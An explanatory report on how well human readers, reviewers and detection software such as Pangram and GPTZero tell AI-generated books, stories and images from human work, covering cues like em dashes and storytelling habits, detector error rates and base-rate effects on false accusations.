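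Not everyone who uses ChatGPT a lot can spot its writing. Russell and colleagues chose these five people because they were good at it. One had stood out in a pilot study. To find the other four, they tested ten professional writers and editors who also used chatbots frequently, and only four passed. One of the four people who did badly on the first 60 articles used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

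The five also varied a good deal in accuracy. Across all 300 articles, the best recognised 97% of the AI articles and the worst 59%. The worst had done well until the o1-pro articles, but caught only 17% of those, and none once o1-pro was avoiding the known clues. This person had taken slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. A publisher that relied on one confident editor might do much worse than the majority vote suggests.

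The study has little evidence about fiction. In the pilot, five people also judged AI stories and stories from a Reddit writing forum. The four weaker judges recognised 62.5% of the AI stories, and the averages imply that the fifth, the future expert, recognised nearly all of them. But the researchers thought the stories were too easy to tell apart, because Reddit users write "u" for "you" and type in capitals, and the AI wasn't told to do the same.

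Short training seems to help much less than years of practice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which training raised people's accuracy to only about 55%, though the AI text came from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT.

Artists have a smaller advantage with pictures. In the Astral Codex Ten test, professional artists scored 66%, people who hated AI art 64%, and professional artists who hated it 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which is practically impossible by guessing. Some of them may be unusually good at spotting AI art, but the test was online and anonymous, and Chen and colleagues point out that some respondents may have seen the pictures discussed beforehand or taken the test twice.

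The review by Ramos suggests that such people are exceptional. It covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell human from AI content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. Six studies concluded that people could, and the other seven reached no firm conclusion. People did best with voices and worst with text.

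The review probably slightly understates how well people can tell AI work from human work. Ramos calculated the uncertainty in each study from the number of judges, ignoring how many works each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course identified AI personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because there were only two of them, the review doesn't count their result as clearly better than chance. Ramos also searched only one database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of more than 22,000 records.

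Most of the 30 studies also tested material unlike books and games, such as restaurant reviews, exam questions and radiology reports. The most relevant one asked 576 Hungarian readers whether a person or an AI had written each short narrative, and they got 66% right. In another, two expert poets both identified the AI poem, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

### From experiments to novels and covers

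A whole novel gives a reader far more evidence than a 450-word extract. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with stories that five AI models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. Software could still tell them apart after the researchers edited the stories to remove differences in style, because the models made similar storytelling choices. It scored about 94 on a 100-point measure that counts both missed AI stories and false alarms. These choices may hardly show in a short extract, even one that imitates an author's sentences well. But the software found this pattern by comparing thousands of stories, and a reader with one novel might not notice it.

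Short extracts are a better guide to what shoppers notice *before* they pay, since shoppers usually see only the opening pages. The experiments by Porter and Machery, Chakrabarty and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues also used AI text that no person had rewritten. A novel for sale may mix AI and human passages, or a person may have carefully edited the AI text, and either could make it harder to recognize.

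The organiser of the picture test warns that it isn't representative, because he screened out errors that many everyday AI images still have. This suggests that AI images on social media are often easier to spot than those in the test. But someone selling a book can also discard pictures with errors such as six-fingered hands, so a commercial cover may have more in common with the test's hand-picked pictures than with typical AI output.

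Volunteers in these experiments also know that some of the works are by AI, which most shoppers have no particular reason to suspect. In a study that Ramos includes, 21 women held text conversations with an unknown partner. They judged correctly 85% of the time when the researchers had warned them that the partner might be an AI, and 52% when they hadn't. The study is tiny and isn't about art, but shoppers could easily do worse than volunteers for the same reason.

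The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the works are AI-generated. Experiments usually use about half of each, while a store may have far fewer AI works than human ones. Respondents in the picture test correctly flagged 58% of the AI pictures but also flagged 37% of the human ones. If shoppers judged 100 covers equally well, and 20 were AI-generated, they would flag about 12 of the AI covers and about 30 of the human ones, so roughly seven in ten accusations would be false. Given 100 books with the same mix, one of the five frequent chatbot users would correctly flag about 19 AI books and wrongly flag about three human ones, if they judged books as well as they judged the first batch of articles.

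The results also depend on which models the researchers tested. The poems came from ChatGPT-3.5, and the fiction and articles from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-pro. The picture test used 2024 image generators, including DALL-E 3. Much stronger models have since replaced them all, so the scores may no longer hold. Better models should be harder to recognise, but people also learn to spot them. When Russell and colleagues gave their experts articles from the newly released o1-pro, four of the five did about as well as before, although the group felt less confident.

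## Which signs do readers and viewers rely on, and do they hold up?

A *cue* is a feature of a work, or of how it is sold, that people take as a sign that AI or a human made it. Prose cues are habits of wording, such as frequent dashes, groups of three, "not X but Y" sentences, stock metaphors and repeated words. Image cues are visual mistakes, such as malformed hands, unreadable lettering, physically impossible objects and details that don't match. Production cues are signs of how someone made or sold the work, such as an author nobody can trace, a chatbot's reply left in the text and citations to sources that don't exist.

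A good cue is common in AI work and rare in human work. Many popular ones are common in both.

### What suspicious reviewers point to

In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (September 2026), the independent researcher Victor Dibia studied which signs of AI readers mention unprompted. Dibia collected Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, three of which were about AI, and focused on the 863 reviews that gave one to three stars. Most came from the reviews customers had voted most helpful, so they show the criticism shoppers are most likely to see. Readers in general may suspect AI less often than these reviewers do.

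OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 on five kinds of complaint, including that AI had written the book. It was instructed not to give a high score just because the book was *about* AI. A score of 5 or more counted as an accusation. A second model rescored a sample and gave the same score for AI suspicion 99.2% of the time. Dibia also scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on whether 49 of them were accusations.

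By this measure, 38 reviews, or 4.4%, alleged AI authorship, although two of them did not mention AI. The rate was 35.1% for books on generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 0.8% for books on American history. The generative AI figure comes from only 37 reviews. Thirteen of them alleged AI authorship, and nine of those were about the same self-published book.

Two AI models then sorted the remaining 36 accusations by the main evidence that each reviewer gave, and agreed on 30 of them.

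| Main evidence in the review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images or ChatGPT-style formatting | 4 |
| An author who can't be traced | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Only seven reviewers relied mainly on visible AI output or a missing author. Most of the others described faults that were already common in bad books before ChatGPT. These reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while the frequent chatbot users tested by Russell and colleagues took flawless grammar as one.

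A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers suspect AI. Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, self-help or gardening. The reviews can't show whether this is because books about AI contain more AI text or because the subject makes readers think of it.

Dibia distinguishes "ambient" suspicion from corroborated suspicion. Ambient suspicion comes from a single reviewer, who may mean little more than that the writing is generic. Corroborated suspicion comes from several reviewers of the same book who independently cite concrete evidence. Of the 20 books that drew any accusation, eight drew at least two. Reviewers pointed to production evidence, such as generated pictures or a missing author, for only four of those eight.

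Agreement among reviewers that a book is AI-generated isn't enough without supporting evidence. One computer-certification guide from an established publisher drew four accusations of being AI-generated, but reviewers of such guides cited bad writing or style, or gave no reason. These guides follow a published list of exam topics, so they tend to be formulaic whoever writes them. Reviewers can also read each other's reviews, so the four accusations may not be independent.

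Two of the 36 accusations can't be true. In 2024 a reviewer complained that most of a 2018 book was AI-generated. In 2025 another wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, though the reviewer may only have meant this as an insult. More of the accusations could be false, since a publication date can only clear the author of an old book.

### Dashes and "not X but Y"

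The em dash is probably the best-known sign of AI-written prose. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, but the newer GPT-5.4 used only 1.43, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even this tiny sample included an essay with a higher rate than any model's average.

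Dashes are also easy to avoid. When Freeburg told the models not to use them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stopped completely, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

Sentences that reject one thing to assert another are currently a better cue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers about language technology. It appeared about 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. It was even more frequent in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used this kind of phrasing about 12 times as often as human web writers.

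In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) compared 1,400 opening chapters by GPT-5 with 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. The word that most distinguished the AI chapters was "not". But the vocabulary differed only modestly overall, mostly in pronouns and other small words that few readers would consciously notice.

A difference that shows up across thousands of texts may not help much in judging a single one. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two experienced researchers from the team marked each "rather than" that annoyed them, without knowing which year it came from. They marked almost none of the 2019 examples and about one in ten of the 2026 ones, but they seldom agreed on which. Two readers may therefore both feel that a text sounds like AI while reacting to different sentences.

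### Why prose cues go stale

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) tracked four prose cues in a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages that a public archive had collected between January 2021 and July 2026. The table shows how often each cue appears per 10,000 words on pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Period | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | "Not just X, it's Y" |
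|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Late 2025 | 8.58 | 51.08 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

The Oxford comma comes before "and" in a list of three or more things, so it is the closest measure here of AI's tendency to group things in threes. The AI vocabulary includes stock metaphors such as "tapestry" and "landscape", and ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". Critics of *Shy Girl* also counted repeated words, but such counts mean little without the usual rate in similar human novels.

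All four cues became more common as AI text spread. In July 2026 an AI detector found signs of AI in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But the right baseline depends on the kind of writing. Even in early 2026 these webpages had about 11 em dashes per 10,000 words, while the human essays in Freeburg's count averaged about 32. A reader who judged essays by the rate for webpages would suspect many human essayists of using AI.

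AI vocabulary and the "not just X, it's Y" construction both became slightly less common in early 2026, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. One small dip could be chance, especially since only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. It could also have happened because newer models lost some of the habits that people complained about.

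OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used about a seventh as many dashes as its GPT-4.1. Freeburg argues that a model's dash rate depends mostly on the last stage of training, when a company rewards answers that people prefer. A company can therefore reduce a habit once it becomes notorious.

The same training may create new habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that it made "rather than" common in AI writing, because ruling something out makes a single answer look careful. People who compare two short answers never see the phrase repeated forty times in a long document. The researchers expect that if companies suppress only this phrase, models will start using another device with the same effect. Someone who learned to spot AI by its dashes would now miss much AI text and would still wrongly suspect people who use them.

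A rise in em dashes across many texts can't show which of them were written with AI. *The em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of congressional press releases with at least one unspaced em dash was stable for four years, then rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025. Congressional staff may well have started using AI, but many offices also hired new people after the 2024 election, and some of them may just use more em dashes.

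### Hands, lettering and other visual mistakes

Image cues work best when a highly polished picture contains a mistake that a skilled person would be unlikely to make. An image generator may produce a beautifully shaded hand with six fingers, while even an illustrator who draws hands clumsily will usually include five. Other suspicious mistakes include a shop sign in letters from no known alphabet, a bridge whose cables attach to nothing, and a necklace that turns into a collar halfway round.

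Two of the gardening books in the Dibia study drew complaints about pictures. One buyer of a colouring book thought a little figure on a tree stump was a carrot because it had leaves growing out of its head. The buyer added that such mistakes were easy to miss until you started colouring, by which time you had already paid for the book. Another reviewer complained that a herbal guide showed the wrong plants, which might be due to AI or to someone choosing stock photographs carelessly.

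Human artists sometimes miscount fingers, or lose part of a strap while combining layers. A visual mistake is a good reason to ask for the artist's sketches, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI made the picture. A flawed cover also isn't evidence that AI wrote the book, since a human novelist may not know how the publisher got the cover.

A lack of visible mistakes is almost no evidence that a person made a picture. Most people did poorly on the Astral Codex Ten test, which left out pictures with obvious errors. Sellers can also paint over errors, and newer image generators make fewer of them.

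### Leftover replies, invented quotations and missing authors

Readers of Lena McDonald's romance novel *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a sentence in the third chapter that began "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style". J. Bree is another novelist. The sentence was gone from the copy 404 Media bought for its article *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*, but screenshots remained on Amazon and Goodreads. Daily Dot quotes similar text left in books by two other romance authors, including a sentence that starts "Here's an advanced version of your passage".

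Such a sentence in a novel very likely means that someone asked a chatbot to rewrite that passage, but it doesn't show who asked or whether AI wrote the rest of the book. Sellers can correct an e-book after publication, so the surviving evidence may be a screenshot, which someone could fake. Matching screenshots from several buyers are much harder to dismiss. Few books will contain such a sentence, though, because one careful read-through is enough to remove it.

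Invented quotations are also easy to check. In May 2026 The New York Times found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book about how AI affects truth. The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations credited to one of her books weren't in it and were also wrong. A quotation from the scholar Meredith Broussard was real but came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited.

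Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", called them an accident and took full responsibility. He said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, which he had already disclosed in the book's acknowledgments. The false quotations don't show who wrote the text around them.

Without that statement, the quotations would have shown only that nobody had checked them, because people misquoted and made up sources long before chatbots existed. Several such errors in a recent book still make AI a likely explanation, since chatbots readily produce plausible quotations that nobody said. Checking a quotation means opening the cited book or writing to the person quoted, and doesn't require judging the style. But the quotations in *The Future of Truth* got into print even though the book had a publisher, a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner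 and endorsements from well-known journalists. This sign doesn't help with most novels, because they don't cite anything.

An untraceable author is weaker evidence, since many honest writers use pen names. It matters more if the seller claims the author has credentials. If a herbal guide is credited to a clinician with a named practice, and a buyer finds that neither the clinician nor the practice exists, the seller has lied about something readers rely on for their safety. This would be good evidence of fraud, though a person could still have written the text.

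### Storytelling habits

Storytelling choices may remain useful signs of AI writing for longer than prose habits, because changing a plot takes more work than deleting dashes. *StoryScope* (April 2026) found that software can recognise AI fiction by such choices. Its human stories came from published anthologies in Books3, a large dataset of copied books. An AI model derived a writing prompt from each story, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote their own versions. This produced 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

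To find questions to ask about every story, the researchers then had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of the stories by plot, characters, timing and so on, compare the summaries, and suggest questions that might tell the writers apart. After removing duplicates, they had 304 questions, each with a fixed set of answers. The questions cover, for example, how often the story jumps in time and whether the narrator addresses the reader. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered all of them for each story. The researchers trained a program to guess from the answers whether a person or an AI had written the story, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

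Five in every six stories were by AI, so a program that always answered "AI" would have been right 83% of the time. To keep such a program from scoring well, the researchers used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the human and AI stories. Their program scored 96.0 out of 100 with all the questions, 93.2 without the 47 style-related ones, and 85.8 with only the main style questions. Three programs that they trained on the text of the stories scored 99.7 or more. Binoculars, a ready-made detector that they used without such training, scored only 55.9.

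The storytelling questions have the advantage that they still work after a story has been edited. After Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten description and similar faults, the score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

These are some of the largest differences:

| Storytelling choice | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
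| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices decide the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| Addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

An ordinary reader can notice any of these signs, but none is strong evidence on its own. Suppose AI wrote 20 of every 100 stories on sale and the percentages in the table apply. About 16 AI stories would convey emotion mainly through physical sensations such as tight chests and cold sweats, but so would about 30 human ones. A reader who accused all 46 authors of using AI would be wrong in about two-thirds of cases.

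The program does well because it combines hundreds of answers, which a reader can't do by eye. A list of 30 questions still scored 84.8, but readers using it would have to answer consistently. Two people who answered 240 of the questions about twelve stories agreed only 77% of the time.

The results may not carry over to the books that people most often accuse. The human stories were good enough for a publisher to put in an anthology. A self-published romance by a person might also have one plot, a clear moral and repeated mentions of a racing heart, and *StoryScope* doesn't show how often the program would classify such books as AI-generated. Each AI story also came from a single prompt. Someone like Coral Hart, who plans the characters and chapters before the software drafts anything, could ask for flashbacks and an unresolved ending from the start. The editing test didn't cover this, because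 it only changed finished stories.

### Ranking the cues

From strongest to weakest, as evidence for someone who has only the finished work:

1. A chatbot's reply left in the text, if several buyers have seen it. Someone almost certainly used AI on that passage.
2. Several quotations or sources that don't exist. AI is the likely cause in a recent book, but it may have done only the research.
3. An impossible structure or nonsense lettering in an otherwise polished picture. This is fairly good evidence about the picture and none about the text.
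4. An untraceable author with false credentials. The seller is dishonest, and may or may not have used AI.
5. Many of the storytelling habits together. They justify a closer look at the book, but not an accusation.
6. Dashes, groups of three, favourite words and "not X but Y". These are useful for tracking thousands of texts and very weak evidence about one.
7. Shallow content or bad grammar. Either is a good reason to return a book, whoever wrote it.

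## How accurate is detection software?

Anyone who suspects a novel was written by AI can paste a chapter into a detector and get a percentage within seconds. The best detectors now almost never flag prose written without AI, but they are much less reliable on text that a person and an AI both worked on. The percentage is also easy to misread.

### How text detectors work

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. The language model behind a chatbot writes by giving each possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the likelier words. A detector can run a similar model over a finished text and record the probability of each word in it. *Perplexity* summarizes these probabilities as one number. If the words had an average probability (strictly, a geometric average) of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if the average was one in fifty, it is 50. Low perplexity suggested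 that AI had written the text, as did low *burstiness*, which means that the text is about equally predictable throughout.

But people can write predictably too. Bradley Emi of Pangram, quoted in eSchool News (2025), points out that people learning English have a smaller vocabulary and can't yet form unusual sentences, so their writing has low perplexity and a detector can easily mistake it for AI. Emi has a rival method to sell, but *AI与人* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the same problem for non-native writers and for scholars with a very strict style. It adds that some universities stopped or restricted their use of detectors because of this problem.

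Newer detectors such as Pangram are *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort texts. Pangram's training data pairs each human text with an AI version of the same piece, which the company calls a "synthetic mirror". The pairing matters because a classifier can learn any difference between the two groups. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI ones were essays, it might just learn to tell reviews from essays. The company also finds examples that the classifier is likely to get wrong and trains it on them repeatedly.

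*Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) describes Pangram as a language model that the company fine-tuned to classify texts. It doesn't measure perplexity or check for a list of suspicious features. Users can see a list of phrases that are common in AI writing, but the classifier doesn't use that list, so an author can't rebut a flag by explaining away the listed phrases. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has described the detector as essentially a black box that can't provide a detailed explanation of why it flagged a text.

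GPTZero, another popular detector, still relies on the older method of measuring perplexity and burstiness, according to the research group Epoch AI. It did almost as well as Pangram when Epoch tested both. But the human texts in that test came from well-known writers, so it couldn't show whether GPTZero is fair to people who are still learning English.

### What a score of 78% means

Pangram gave *Shy Girl*, whose author denies using AI, a score of 78% AI, according to a Wired report cited by Zhang. The score is roughly the share of the text that the software classifies as resembling AI writing. It is not the probability that AI wrote the novel, or the share of the words that AI wrote.

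Pangram scores a long text by splitting it into passages and giving each one a number from 0 to 1 for how much AI appears to have shaped it. According to the company's model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a passage scoring 0.25 or less counts as human, one between 0.25 and 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, one between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI.

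The percentage for a whole book then depends on how someone adds up the passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every passage not labeled human. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026), which compared detectors, counted AI-assisted text as half. If a novel has 400 equally long passages, and Pangram labels 312 of them AI-assisted and the rest human, the novel is 78% AI by the first method and 39% by the second.

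The scale measures how much a text differs from a human original. To build it, Pangram had three AI models edit human texts, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". It then measured how much each edited version differed from its original, with untouched human text at 0 and a fully AI-generated version at 1. The detector learned to estimate that difference from the edited version alone, since a teacher or publisher won't normally have the earlier draft.

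In one of Pangram's demonstrations, ChatGPT edited a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. A version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52, which Pangram classed at the time as lightly edited. A version with more vibrant language scored 0.79. A version rewritten in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 and was labelled "fully AI", although all of its ideas had come from a person. When AI rephrases a whole draft like this, nobody can sort the words into human and AI ones, so there is no true percentage for a detector to measure.

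For a feature in August 2026, Nature tested an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, who reported writing the first draft alone, having AI polish it and then editing the result by hand. According to Zhang, an older version of Pangram scored the article 100% AI and the newer Pangram 4 scored it 96%. If Vicario's description is right, the software correctly detected AI use, but anyone who read the score as a measure of who did the work would be badly misled.

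Detectors can misjudge how much of a text AI wrote. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* describes a test of Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, on essays whose AI-written share was known. Turnitin often overestimated that share when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently underestimated it when AI had written 70% or more.

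The surrounding text can also change the result. In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in an old post, and Pangram scored the disputed section of about 300 words as 100% AI. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's* Brittle (deBoer, 2026), he denies using AI and reports that the full post of about 5,000 words scored as 100% human. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, those scored as human too. These results can't all be right, whoever wrote the section. Nature also found that a passage could score differently on its own than inside its article.

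### How often detectors flag human writing

The usual way to measure false positives is to test detectors on text from before ChatGPT. In 2026 the Authors Guild ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier (*Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, 2026). Every score should have been close to zero. Sidekicker.ai gave all ten articles at least 71%, and ZeroGPT gave the Guild's obituary of Joan Didion 66%.

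Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. It took them from archived copies from before 2022.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, had the largest share of novel excerpts. About half of its 1,992 human-written passages were excerpts, averaging nearly 1,000 words, from novels published before 2000. The rest included news, reviews and résumés. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free one trained on the output of a much older AI model.

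| Detector | AI score on ten old articles | Flagged among 495 passages | Flagged among 1,000 novel excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | – | 0% | 0.45% |
| Originality.ai | 0–1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Grammarly | 0–9% | – | – |
| ZeroGPT | 5–76% | – | – |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71–100% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | – | – | 53% |

The choice of detector matters a lot. A bad one can report a high percentage of AI text in a novel written without AI, and a screenshot of that result looks as official as one from a good detector.

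A detector that does well on one kind of writing may do worse on another. Originality.ai was almost perfect on the Guild's articles, but 16 of its 19 mistakes in the Epoch test were on fiction, where it flagged about one in ten human-written passages as AI-generated.

The Chicago figures for novels probably overstate accuracy a little. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off score that worked best on the same passages they were testing. The novels also came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, some of which are in Pangram's training data, so the results are weaker evidence of how well detectors would judge a new self-published romance. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every detector and all six kinds of text, Pangram still flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

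A detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%, which would be serious for a publisher with thousands of manuscripts. Larger tests narrow the range. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it flagged one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period when AI text should have been almost absent.

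Pangram reports one false positive in about 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Given the outside results, a rate of about one in 10,000 seems believable for ordinary English prose.

Pangram 3.3 wrongly flags some kinds of human writing more often than others. On the company's own test sets, it flagged 0.01% of long English creative writing but 0.49% of poetry, or about one poem in 200. Masrour and colleagues also warn in the model card of more false positives on bullet-point lists, technical manuals and writing that follows a template. This could affect honest writers of formulaic books such as exam guides, which human reviewers already tend to suspect.

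The Authors Guild worries that detectors are especially likely to mistake experienced writers' work for AI writing, because language models learned from polished prose and produce something like it. That is a reasonable fear about detectors in general, but there is little evidence that it applies to the best ones, since Pangram and GPTZero didn't flag any passages by the well-known authors in Epoch's test.

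### AI text that detectors miss

The Guild's trial included no AI text, so it couldn't measure how much AI text any of the five detectors would miss, and a detector that labelled all text human would have got a perfect score.

Commercial detectors catch nearly all AI text that comes straight from a simple request. Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 297 passages, using short instructions such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Epoch also had the models read five passages by a real author and write something new in that author's style.

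| Share of imitations missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Epoch counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. If it had counted those verdicts as detections, Pangram's overall figure would have been 6% and GPTZero's 9%.

The fiction row is reassuring for book publishers, but it covers only 99 passages, and models can imitate human writing more closely than they did there. In an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, Pangram flagged only one of the 30 extracts written by models fine-tuned on an author's complete works. A low score is therefore good evidence that a writer didn't carelessly use a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they didn't make a determined effort to pass off AI text as their own.

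Software sold to disguise AI writing also works against some detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one such program, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. Pangram still caught almost all the longer passages. Its maker claims that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 such programs, but new programs will keep appearing.

Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. In the Chicago study, Pangram's false positive rate rose from zero on novel excerpts to 2.5% on restaurant reviews of under 50 words, and it also missed more AI text. A back-cover blurb or one suspicious paragraph is therefore a poor sample to test. Detectors also do worse outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught about 71% of the AI texts in other languages. This is a problem for publishers of translations and for most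 of the world's publishers.

General-purpose chatbots used to be poor detectors, but that changed during 2026. Desai and colleagues tested ten of them on more than 36,000 documents, one at a time, with the same instructions and no internet access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose, averaged over several kinds of human and AI writing, rose from 75% for GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

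Chatbots can give reasons for their verdicts, which Pangram can't, but those reasons are worth checking. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern AI, though an AI-generated novel can be set in 1985. When it used this argument on human texts that AI had rewritten, it was right only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts overall. Still, dates rarely decided its verdicts, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of its verdicts on either the prose or the ideas.

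### Text that a person and an AI both worked on

Detection software gives much less consistent results on human writing that AI has edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. By contrast, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram labelled many AI-rewritten abstracts "fully human-written", from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

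A detector flagged most light edits in one test but missed many rewrites in another. The tests used different AI models and instructions, which may explain the difference. In the second test, the number of misses depended strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting, so a publisher can't assume that a detector's results on last year's chatbot apply to this year's.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some of the collections used by Desai and colleagues classify any text that has passed through an AI model as AI prose, even when the model changed about 2% of the words. Pangram flags a text only when the editing passes a certain threshold. A publisher that allows AI for correcting grammar would consider a flag on a lightly edited text a false accusation, while one that bans AI altogether would consider it correct.

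Verdicts of "mixed" or "AI-assisted" are weaker evidence than a verdict of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. False positives were very rare when only "AI" verdicts counted, but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. Pangram found a similar pattern in peer reviews from 2022, where its detector wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

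Where the ideas came from mostly doesn't affect a detector's result. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human 96% of the time. A novelist who takes a whole plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence will therefore usually pass, although the Authors Guild would want readers to know that the plot came from AI. Detecting borrowed ideas is a separate task, and software is getting better at it. A specialised detector called IdeaLens recognised the AI's ideas in 68% of the same stories, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98%.

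### From an error rate to an accusation

As with readers' accusations, the chance that a flag from detection software is wrong depends partly on what share of the works checked are by AI.

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, 200 of them written by AI. Its detector catches 95% of the AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It will correctly flag 190 manuscripts and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 that people wrote. About 34% of its 288 flags will therefore be wrong, even though it is right about 99% of the human manuscripts.

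The result depends heavily on the assumptions. These figures are illustrative, and the detector catches 95% of AI manuscripts in every row.

| AI manuscripts in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 190 | about 1 | about 0.5% |
| 200 | 10% | 190 | 980 | 84% |

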